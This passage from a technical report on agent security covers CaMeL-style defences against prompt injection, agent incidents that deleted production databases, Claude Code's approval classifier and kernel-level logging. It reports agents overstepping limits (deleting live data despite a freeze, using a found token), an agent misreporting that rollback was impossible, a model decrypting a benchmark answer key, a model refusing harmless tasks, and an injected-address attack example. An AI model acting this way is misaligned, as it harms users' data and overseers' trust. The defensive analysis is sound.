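1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before the agent has opened any file or web page.
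2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and calls the tools. Their results go into variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and has to answer in a format that the plan specifies.
4. The interpreter tags every value. A value made from several others inherits all their sources, and only people who may read every one of them may read the result.
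5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows the call or refuses it.

The policy check runs outside both models, so no wording in a document can make it grant an exception. The design also helps with privacy, because the provider of the privileged model sees the request but none of the files. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's machine. An LLM router in front of the privileged model would also learn much less than it does from an ordinary agent.

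### One request, with an honest document and a hostile one

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Monday's meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in the project document. The privileged model might write this plan, which resembles one of Willison's examples:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
document = read_file("project document")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", document)
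send_email(recipient=address, body=notes)
```

The notes file is shared with three addresses: the user's, Bob's and Dana's. The interpreter records these as the readers of `notes`. The developer's policy for email is

allow send_email(*r*, *b*) only if *r* ∈ *R*(*b*)

where *r* is the recipient, *b* is the body of the message and *R*(*b*) is the set of addresses that may receive it.

If nobody has tampered with the document, the quarantined model finds Bob's address and returns it. The address is in *R*(notes), so the policy allows the call and the email goes out.

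In the hostile version, an attacker has added text to the document that gives the attacker's address as Bob's new one and instructs the agent to send every file in the project folder there too. The other files are not sent, because the quarantined model cannot call tools and the plan has no line that sends them. But the quarantined model may well return the false address in the correct format.

| Value | Recorded source | Honest document | Hostile document |
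|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | Monday's notes | Monday's notes |
| `address` | Project document, through the quarantined model | Bob's address | Attacker's address |
| Policy on `send_email` | | Allows the call | Refuses the call |

The policy stops the plan from using the value of `address` as the recipient. Willison's original pattern had no such check and would have sent the notes to the attacker. It protected the choice of actions but not the data used in them. The CaMeL researchers identified this weakness, and Willison agrees with them.

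The recorded source of `address` is the same in both runs, since the interpreter can't distinguish an honest document from a hostile one. A policy that refused every address taken from a document would have blocked Bob's too. The actual policy works because it compares the address with something the attacker doesn't control, the list of people who share the notes. If Bob had changed his address, the policy would refuse his new one, and the agent would have to ask the user.

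### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting text in what the agent reads. The original CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), reports that an agent with CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The agent with CaMeL therefore solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

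Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo that they built. Running CaMeL in every agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. They had turned off all the policies, so this reduction came entirely from fixing the plan in advance. In five trials, CaMeL also stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack, in which text planted in a public table had led a database agent to fetch private records. The attack failed because the planted text couldn't add a query to a plan that already existed.

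CaMeL could do little for the strongest models on this benchmark, because almost no attack on GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 succeeded without it. Fable 5 also often refused harmless tasks, which may have helped, since an attacker can't hijack a task the model never starts. On the separate test of industrial work, CaMeL lowered the two models' completion rates by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Shumailov worked on both papers, so the second paper's account of CaMeL's drawbacks is believable.

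For a developer who uses one of these models, CaMeL's main advantage is against attackers who adapt. Its protection against known attacks alone would not seem to justify the 13-point loss. Gray Swan's automated attacker improved by rewriting its text until a model obeyed, but no rewriting can add a step to a plan that the privileged model wrote before the text arrived. This protection seems to justify the loss for an agent that can read private files and send mail, but much less so for one that only answers questions about public web pages.

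### What "provable" covers

The guarantee has two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent takes only paths already in the plan, and only trusted information determined the plan. The second is that the interpreter applies the policy to every tool call. Neither part depends on whether the quarantined model resists injection.

Both parts depend on what counts as trusted. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it would not have stopped Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which an employee pasted in the hostile prompt. The privileged model also reads tool descriptions, so a server like the one in the Deadbugz campaign could influence the plan itself. A malicious router could replace the whole program on its way back from the privileged model. In any of these cases, a policy might still stop the resulting tool call, but the guarantee about the plan would no longer hold.

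Untrusted text can also affect which of its allowed paths a plan takes. If a plan pays invoices marked urgent immediately and queues the rest, a sender can get paid sooner by marking an invoice urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It does not violate control-flow integrity, because the privileged model wrote both branches.

A stricter property, noninterference, rules this out. Under noninterference, changing the untrusted input must not change what an observer sees the agent do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models agents in a small formal language and proves a noninterference theorem for it. In its version of CaMeL, an agent extracts an address from an email and sends a message to it. Injected text can't change the message's subject or body, but the address can't be protected this way because the user wants it to come from the email.

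A proof about a design also doesn't guarantee that a particular program follows it. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss an influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a plan sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the page determined the result. CaMeL also retries after a failure, which can leak information because each policy refusal can reveal something about the data. The multi-agent version doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak.

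### Writing the policies

The CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is not fully solved and lists the need to write and maintain policies as an important limitation. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still struggles with the access rules of Amazon's cloud, so he is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about policies. A policy that is too strict also produces many approval requests, which people tend to approve without much thought.

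The objection is strongest for a personal assistant that might be asked to do anything. A company that builds a mail agent for purchasing can have a developer write the rules once, and a general rule such as "send data only to people who may already read it" covers many tasks. The multi-agent results also show that CaMeL is useful before anyone has written a policy, although without a policy the agent would have sent Bob's notes to the attacker.

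Some rules are hard to express as a check on a single tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent for a security team that has to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A policy that runs when the agent calls a tool can't easily detect that a later step is missing. In their system, the rule looks like this:

always (ticket open ⇒ eventually ticket closed)

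Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every possible path through those states for one that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. CaMeL still enforces its own policies when the plan runs, because some values, such as the actual address in `address`, are unknown until then.

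Checking a plan early prevents an agent from completing most of a long investigation before finding that it lacks approval for the last step. But the checker has to treat a loop as if it might repeat any number of times, so it can reject safe plans. CaMeLoT can also have a language model translate rules from plain English. Conventional code then rejects badly formed rules and rules about tools that don't exist. A rule can pass these checks and still not mean what the user wanted, so a person should read the translated rules.

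### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A CaMeL agent has to plan for every possibility in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can read a file and then decide what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the CaMeL agent's failed tasks to this. In some tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In others, a subordinate agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued unchanged.

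The privileged model also has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers must document the output's exact format in advance. The researchers had to add these descriptions to every tool in both of their tests. They consider this a small, one-time job for developers, which is fair for a fixed set of tools but less so for an agent that finds new MCP servers as it works.

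Better models reduce this limitation because they can write branches for more of what might happen, but they can't remove it entirely. A coding agent asked to fix whatever is in the error reports can't plan the fix before reading them, and agentjacking exploits this kind of request. Skills are even harder to handle, because the agent is supposed to follow instructions that someone else wrote. A skill can't shape the plan if the interpreter treats it as data, but treating skills as trusted lets a malicious one shape the plan too.

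Some researchers accept this loss of flexibility in exchange for security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers from organizations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The paper's patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction is reasonable for an agent with one job, such as the office assistant's mail agent. Developers of general coding agents will be harder to persuade to accept it, because those agents are popular largely for their ability to change course.

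Some products check tool calls outside the model with simpler rules. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies restrict which files and network addresses a call can reach. CaMeL's policies can also depend on where each argument came from. Because the simpler rules don't require a complete program in advance, they suit agents that change their plans. However, they would let the mail agent send Bob's notes to any address the mail service accepts.

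### False content in permitted actions

CaMeL doesn't ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true. If the hostile document had listed Dana's address in place of Bob's, the policy would have allowed the email to go to Dana, because she may read the notes. Similarly, if a supplier's web page lists a false price, the office assistant will put that price in its table and send the table to Dana as planned.

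CaMeL doesn't guarantee protection against this, but the attacker gains far less than by controlling the agent. Sending the notes to the wrong colleague is a much smaller problem than sending the project folder to a stranger. With some tools, though, a single false value can do serious damage, and a policy can be stricter for those tools. One of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids a payment if untrusted text has influenced either the recipient or the amount. That rule suits an agent that pays salaries from a fixed list, but an agent that pays invoices has to take the amount from the invoice, so someone has to compare it with the order before the money goes out.

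## Harmful actions with no attacker: the Replit deletion and Claude Code's approval checks

An agent can do serious damage even when no attacker has tampered with what it reads. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build and host software by describing it in plain English, deleted a customer's live database. The agent had valid access to the database and had been clearly told not to change anything.

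### The Replit deletion

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, he had spent nine days building an app with the agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

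The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the feature. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news stories repeated the claim. The agent's statement is weak evidence of what went wrong. A model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may not be true, and this one had just given a false account of the rollback feature.

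The deletion was possible because Replit apps used one database for both development and live customer data. Lemkin hadn't realized this. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Within days he announced separate databases, easier restoration and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze.

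According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database, which holds the live data, and can read it only through a read-only copy. But if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from production too. Replit therefore flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy, and waits for approval before applying them.

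### PocketOS, nine months later

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of how this happened.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a credential did not match.
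2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
4. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held live data, without asking for confirmation.

Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

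However, Railway had separate disaster backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who had by then waited more than a day. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

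Replit's agent had production access from the start, while Cursor's agent gained it through a token it found by searching. PocketOS had separated staging from production, which Lemkin could not do, but the token worked in both. Written rules did not stop either agent. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, and both Crane's project rules and Cursor's own instructions warned against destructive actions.

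Both customers were lucky that a usable copy existed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which a production reportedly lost months of work.

### Why a sandbox permits the deletion

An egress allowlist usually can't distinguish a request to delete a database from a request to read it, because both go to the same address. If an agent needs the database to do its job, the developer has to allow that address. The database checks the agent's credential and carries out a deletion if the credential permits it.

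A file limit might have kept the token out of the agent's reach at PocketOS, but it would not have helped Lemkin, whose agent already had the access it needed.

Agents may also exceed their limits without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August. Anthropic has seen a Claude model identify the benchmark it was taking so that it could decrypt the answer key.

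Developers should therefore treat a model's output as an unreliable proposal. A freeze written in a prompt is more text for the model to consider, and the model may still propose a deletion. Removing the agent's permission to write enforces the freeze whatever the model proposes. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build an agent program in which the model proposes an action and the surrounding program decides whether to run it, much as CaMeL's policies do. Their design asks for confirmation before irreversible actions and refuses to proceed if a check fails, though they claim no formal guarantee of safety.

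The same caution applies to an agent's statements about what it has done. Lemkin nearly gave up on his data because he believed the agent when it said a rollback would not work.

### What Anthropic learned about approvals

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before each command, file change or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026.

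Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 20 of every 10,000 proposed actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. Anthropic got better evidence of carelessness from an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

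The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer looking after a company's live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to replace manual approval as the default. But neither point easily explains why the testers became less careful as the session went on.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent write within its workspace without asking and blocks network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. The user can give each remaining prompt more attention, but still has to judge the actions that reach outside the sandbox, including most of those that could damage a production system.

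### How the automatic checker works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the remaining approval prompts with decisions by its classifier. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on their own machine, and the agent deletes the shared copies on the server.

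Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists similar incidents at the company, including an attempt to change the structure of a production database. In one of its examples, an agent gets a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, which closely resembles the start of the PocketOS case. Auto mode is supposed to block this kind of search.

File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Other actions go through up to two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again using step-by-step reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't affect its decision.

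In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, the checker stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of overeager ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions and 20 of them are overeager. At the published rates, the checker would miss 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 of the overeager actions and stop 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9 harmless ones.

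| Action | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager (20) | about 17 | about 3 |
| Harmless (9,980) | about 40 | about 9,940 |

Only about 29% of the stops would be correct, but a wrong stop does little harm. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three stops in a row or 20 in a session. The three missed actions matter more, because one of them could delete a database.

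The 17% comes from 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, or two to six missed actions in the example. The 20 overeager actions are also an assumption, and their real frequency will vary with the model and the task.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. An explicit ban like Lemkin's should be easier for the classifier to apply, because it leaves less room to infer consent.

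### Whether the checker is better than a person

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. If people caught 13.6% of the 20 overeager actions in the example above, about 17 would get through instead of three. This comparison is rough because the testers saw obviously dangerous commands, and overeager actions are often subtler.

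Auto mode did much worse in an outside test on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four common maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and restarting services. The prompts varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%).

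The published figures imply that 51 of those 115 misses never reached the classifier. They were presumably file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows because developers can review them later. But a file in the project can control systems outside it. The classifier also missed about 70% of the risky actions it did examine.

Neither miss rate predicts how often an ordinary user will have a problem. Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that agents attempted in real work, while the outside test's 81% comes from scenarios that tested the limits of what a user had authorized. A language model did much of the labeling in the outside test, though people checked some of its work. Together, the results suggest that the checker is much less reliable when a request is vague.

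Anthropic has improved the checker since its first tests. After these changes, it missed 7% of the artificial attacks supplied by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, down from 12%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That seems right, because auto mode is clearly better than approving everything but can be worse than an attentive engineer.

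### Separate environments and narrow credentials

Separate test and production databases would have prevented Lemkin's loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction. For most development work this is the best remedy, because it doesn't require the model or the user to recognize a dangerous command. However, some faults appear only with live data. A read-only copy like Replit's lets the agent investigate those faults, but someone else must correct the live data.

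Separating staging from production works only if credentials are restricted to match, as PocketOS learned. A short-lived token limited to staging, or one that could only manage domains, could not have deleted production data.

Railway and Crane disagree about whether customers could create tokens with narrower access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the company didn't make this option obvious. Both have a point, because the token types Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. Only Railway's login system for outside apps offers detailed permissions.

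Railway now encourages agents to connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can access. An agent can still misuse any tool that changes something important, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. A short-lived token also allows mistakes until it expires, and the one at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

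### Deletion that can be undone

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway then applied the same delay to the API and to the backups. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, during which its support staff can recover it.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. The service may stop working in the meantime, so the rental companies could still have lost a morning of work. Replit warns that restoring deleted rows is different from recovering a whole database and needs separate backups. The command that deletes the original must not be able to delete the backups too.

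Developers can also make changes to an agent's own workspace reversible. StateFork, a tool from DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University, saves snapshots of an agent's environment and restores earlier ones, whether the agent runs in a container or a virtual machine. Restoring a snapshot can undo damage to the agent's own files, but it can't reverse a request already sent to an outside database or recall an email.

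Claude Cowork offers a simpler protection, a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. The agent may still be able to overwrite a file with useless content, so the folder also needs saved earlier versions of its files.

### Previews and a few approvals

A preview shows the effects of an action before it happens. Railway can collect proposed changes and show the user how they differ from the current setup, and Replit lets users try a database change on a copy of production. Both are more informative than a prompt that shows only a command. PocketOS's agent bypassed Railway's previews by calling the API directly, so a preview protects data only if every way of making the change requires it.

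People seem to examine plans more closely than commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different approach, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

This is a reason to require human approval only for a few actions, such as deleting live data, making payments or changing access rights. The testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Each request should also include the likely effect, for example that the agent will delete 1,206 live records and that the latest backup is three months old.

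Crane proposes requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. Crane's examples are typing the volume's name and replying to a text message or email. But an agent can also type a name, and the office assistant's mail agent could answer a confirmation sent to the employee's inbox, so the channel needs to be chosen carefully.

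## Recording what agents do: an experiment with operating-system evidence

Some harmful actions will get past every preview and approval, and someone then has to work out what the agent did. The agent's own account isn't reliable enough for this. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Developers usually rely on an application log, which the agent program writes as it works. This log can contain the prompts, the tool calls and their results, and any reasons the model gave.

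The operating system can provide a second record. A program has to ask the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. Monitoring software can log these requests, called system calls. The kernel log doesn't record why a program did something, or the readable contents of an encrypted connection. But a tool that secretly reads a password file can't keep the read out of this log just by omitting it from its reply to the agent.

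*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compares the two records. The team, from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, collected both records for each of 4,047 agent sessions and tested how well various detectors could find the malicious sessions.

### How the experiment worked

Each session ran in a new container, where Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on a task in Claude Code. A recording program, strace, followed every process in the container and logged about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also saved the full transcript and the list of tools that MCP servers offered at the start. Because every session had its own container and recorder, they knew which session had caused each event. In a check that ran sessions three at a time, none of 8,240 events appeared in the wrong log.

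The attacks reached the agent through altered MCP servers, hostile files and web pages, saved memories, retrieved documents, and the user's own prompt. The harmless sessions also started programs, read files and contacted outside addresses, so a detector couldn't succeed by treating all such activity as suspicious.

King and colleagues compared ten detectors of four kinds:

- two conventional classifiers that combine many small decision trees
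- two pretrained models for analyzing tables of numbers
- three versions of the language model Qwen, which read a summary of each session and had 14 labelled examples to learn from
- three smaller language models that the researchers trained on the sessions

The first two kinds of detector used 86 numbers per session, such as how many outside addresses a process contacted. Each detector was tested on the application evidence alone, on the kernel log alone, and on both.

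The score for each detector is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen malicious session *s*<sub>+</sub> as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other session *s*<sub>−</sub>:

AUROC = P(*d*(*s*<sub>+</sub>) > *d*(*s*<sub>−</sub>))

Here *d* is the detector's rating, and a tie counts as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### What the kernel log added

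How useful each record was depended on the attack. The table gives scores averaged over the ten detectors for four of the twelve types of attack.

| Attack | Application evidence | Kernel log | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Planting text in a retrieved document | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
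| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first attack, the tool read credentials and copied them without mentioning either step in its reply, so the transcript looked normal. In the third, the harm was all in the text, and the agent's system calls showed nothing unusual.

These detectors had been trained on the same types of attack they were tested on. In a harder test, they had to detect a family of attacks left out of their training examples. All ten still did better with both the kernel log and the application evidence than with the application evidence alone. XGBoost, one of the conventional classifiers, scored 0.750 with the kernel log alone and 0.850 with both.

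A small Llama model that read only the kernel log got the best score in the harder test, 0.922. That score is probably too high. For safety, the simulated attacks sent data to network addresses reserved for examples, which real attackers wouldn't use, and the model may have learned to recognize them. When the researchers hid outside addresses and the names of temporary files and retrained the model, its score fell to 0.759. That score may be too low, because hiding these details also removed clues that would be useful in practice.

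A detector can also learn patterns specific to one agent program. King and colleagues tried four of the detectors on 592 sessions from a different program running a different model. Three still scored above 0.84, but the fourth, a pretrained table model, dropped to 0.662. It had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code always creates and the other program often doesn't. A company that changes its agent software should therefore retest its detectors.

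### Altered MCP servers

King and colleagues also tested two existing security tools on attacks through altered MCP servers. Cisco's MCP scanner reads tool descriptions and argument schemas before an agent uses them. Falco, an open-source rule engine, checks system calls against fixed rules while programs run. The comparison covered 1,871 sessions, and an attack took effect in 731 of them.

| Detector | Evidence | Malicious sessions flagged | Other sessions flagged |
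|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | Tool descriptions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Falco, default rules | Kernel log | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-80B | Both records | 73.2% | 7.3% |
| XGBoost | Both records | 92.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama, trained on the sessions | Kernel log | 98.1% | 2.6% |

The scanner did no better than chance. Of the 82 malicious alterations, 52 changed a server's behavior but not its tool list, so no scanner of tool descriptions could have found them. Many of the others contained hostile instructions in wording that the scanner's patterns didn't cover. The researchers had turned off the scanner's optional language model, which might have recognized some of those.

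The 16.3% may overstate the scanner's errors, because the "other" sessions include some in which the server had been altered but the attack never took effect. The study counted any flag on these sessions as an error, even though the flag was correct about the server. The 15.9% isn't affected by this problem.

Falco failed in the opposite way, by flagging everything. Its default rules raise an alarm when a program starts a command shell, reads a sensitive file or creates a hidden one. These actions are unusual on a web server, but Claude Code does all three in ordinary work. Counting how many rules each session broke didn't help much, scoring about 0.57 over the whole collection. A company could write better rules for agents, so this result applies to Falco's defaults, not to rule engines in general.

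The trained detectors did far better, but they had the advantage of training on examples of the same attacks. The rarity of malicious sessions would also be a problem, as rarity is for registry scanners. If 10 of 10,000 sessions were malicious, only about 2% of XGBoost's alarms would be correct.

The experiment also didn't cover an attack like Deadbugz, which changed its tool descriptions after the third call. The researchers saved the tool list only once, when the session started. The customer's kernel log can't record what a remote server does, because the server runs on its operator's machine.

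### What to record about an outside call

A developer can design a more useful record for calls that leave the sandbox. It should include the agent that requested the call, the input that led to it, the tool and its version, the arguments, the destination, the account, and the result.

Suppose the coder in the office assistant uploads a table of orders to the code host, which is on the egress allowlist. The table below compares an ordinary upload with a theft that works like the Cowork leak.

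| Item | Ordinary upload | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Coder | Coder |
| Input | Employee's request | Employee's request and text from a supplier's page |
| Tool and version | Upload tool, version 2.3 | Upload tool, version 2.3 |
| Arguments | Order table | Order table |
| Destination | Code host | Code host |
| Account | The company's | One the company doesn't recognize |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted |

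A log with only the agent, tool, arguments, destination and result would be identical in both cases. The account used reveals the theft, and the input suggests how it began. The code host's own log wouldn't help the company much, because it would list the upload under the attacker's account.

The account used for an upload can be difficult to record. If the coder uploads the table with a script, the application log may show only that it ran the script, and the kernel log shows a connection to an approved address. The key that identifies the account is inside the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts the request can record a fingerprint of the key instead of the key itself, and compare that fingerprint with those of the company's own keys.

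The input that led to a call is even harder to identify, because a model works from everything in its prompt and no program can determine for certain which sentence was responsible. The log can at least list the sources the agent had read before the call. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the origin of prompts and other inputs so that it can be used in policy decisions before the agent acts. CaMeL's tags track origins more precisely, but only for agents that can work within its restrictions.

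For the tool, the record should include a fingerprint of the definition the agent actually received as well as the version number.

The agent's name is useful only if each agent has its own identity. If all four agents in the office assistant use the employee's password, the mail service's log will show that the employee did everything. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that people commonly share their credentials with agents in this way. It also points out that an ordinary API key doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone who obtains the key can make the same call. When one agent passes work to another, the record should also show who delegated it.

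### Where to put the recorder

King and colleagues ran their recorder inside the agent's container. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could try to detach or interfere with it. The attempt would appear in the log, but their detectors didn't look for it. This setup was acceptable in an experiment with known attacks, but a company should put the recorder where the agent can't reach it.

When an agent runs in a container, the recorder can run on the host, because the container shares the host's kernel. The agent would then have to escape the container to change the log. The proxy can record calls to outside services, and it should also run outside the sandbox. The recorder should send its entries to a separate machine, using credentials that only let it add entries.

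An agent's actions are harder to record in a virtual machine because it has its own kernel. Anthropic ran into this problem when companies evaluated Claude Cowork. Their security teams asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack, didn't show what Claude was doing. Cowork isolates Claude in a virtual machine that appears on the host as a single process, so Claude's activity inside it is hidden from the software.

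Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company could install monitoring software inside a virtual machine, but an attacker who took control of the machine's kernel could disable it. A proxy on the host would still record network connections, but not which files a program opened inside the machine. Choosing a virtual machine over a container therefore partly means trading visibility for stronger isolation. For an agent that runs code from strangers, isolation usually seems more important, provided the proxy's log is good.

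### Hash-chained logs

Even a well-placed log can be altered later by an intruder or a dishonest administrator. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each entry *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, the recorder computes a fingerprint

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *H* computes the fingerprint, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the fingerprint of the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the two together. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.

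Suppose the theft is entry 50 in a log of 100, and someone changes the account in that entry to the company's. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets different values for *h*<sub>50</sub> and every fingerprint after it. Deleting entry 50 has the same effect.

But an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the later fingerprints, or cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. To make either change detectable, the recorder regularly sends its latest fingerprint to a machine the intruder doesn't control. If it does this every minute, an intruder can change only about the last minute of the log without being caught.

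Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable" way. A hash chain makes a log verifiable, but it doesn't stop anyone from destroying the log, so the company also needs a copy elsewhere. The chain also doesn't ensure that the entries are true, so an agent could still record a false reason for an action.

### Volume, privacy and exposed secrets

Detailed logs grow quickly. At the rate in King and colleagues' experiment, a company whose agents ran 1,000 sessions a day would collect about 3.5 million kernel events daily, plus the transcripts. Most of these events would be routine, which makes the important ones harder to find. As a compromise, the company could keep the record of outside calls for a long time and delete most of the kernel log after a few weeks, but an investigator may later need events that were deleted.

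The logs also reveal a lot about the people who use the agents. An office assistant's transcript may include private emails, and its kernel log lists the names of the files it opened. Companies should limit who can read these records and how long they keep them. If a hash chain covers a fingerprint of each entry's contents, and the contents are stored separately, a company can erase someone's personal data and still verify the rest of the log. It should add a random value to each entry's contents before computing the fingerprint, and erase that value along with the contents, so that nobody can recover a short entry by guessing.

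Passwords and keys in the log are a more immediate danger. King and colleagues' recorder kept the full arguments of every program, so it would capture a key typed into a command. Their experiment used fake credentials, but a real log could give an attacker every key the agents had used. NIST notes that organizations often leave keys unprotected in logs. The recorder should replace secrets with fingerprints before saving an entry. This works well for keys the company already knows but can miss a password in the middle of an email.

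A log can also carry an attack, because it contains whatever hostile text the agent has read. If a language model reviews the log, as Qwen did in the experiment, that text may influence its verdict too. The reviewing model should therefore have no tools that could do harm.

### Blocking a call and reviewing it later

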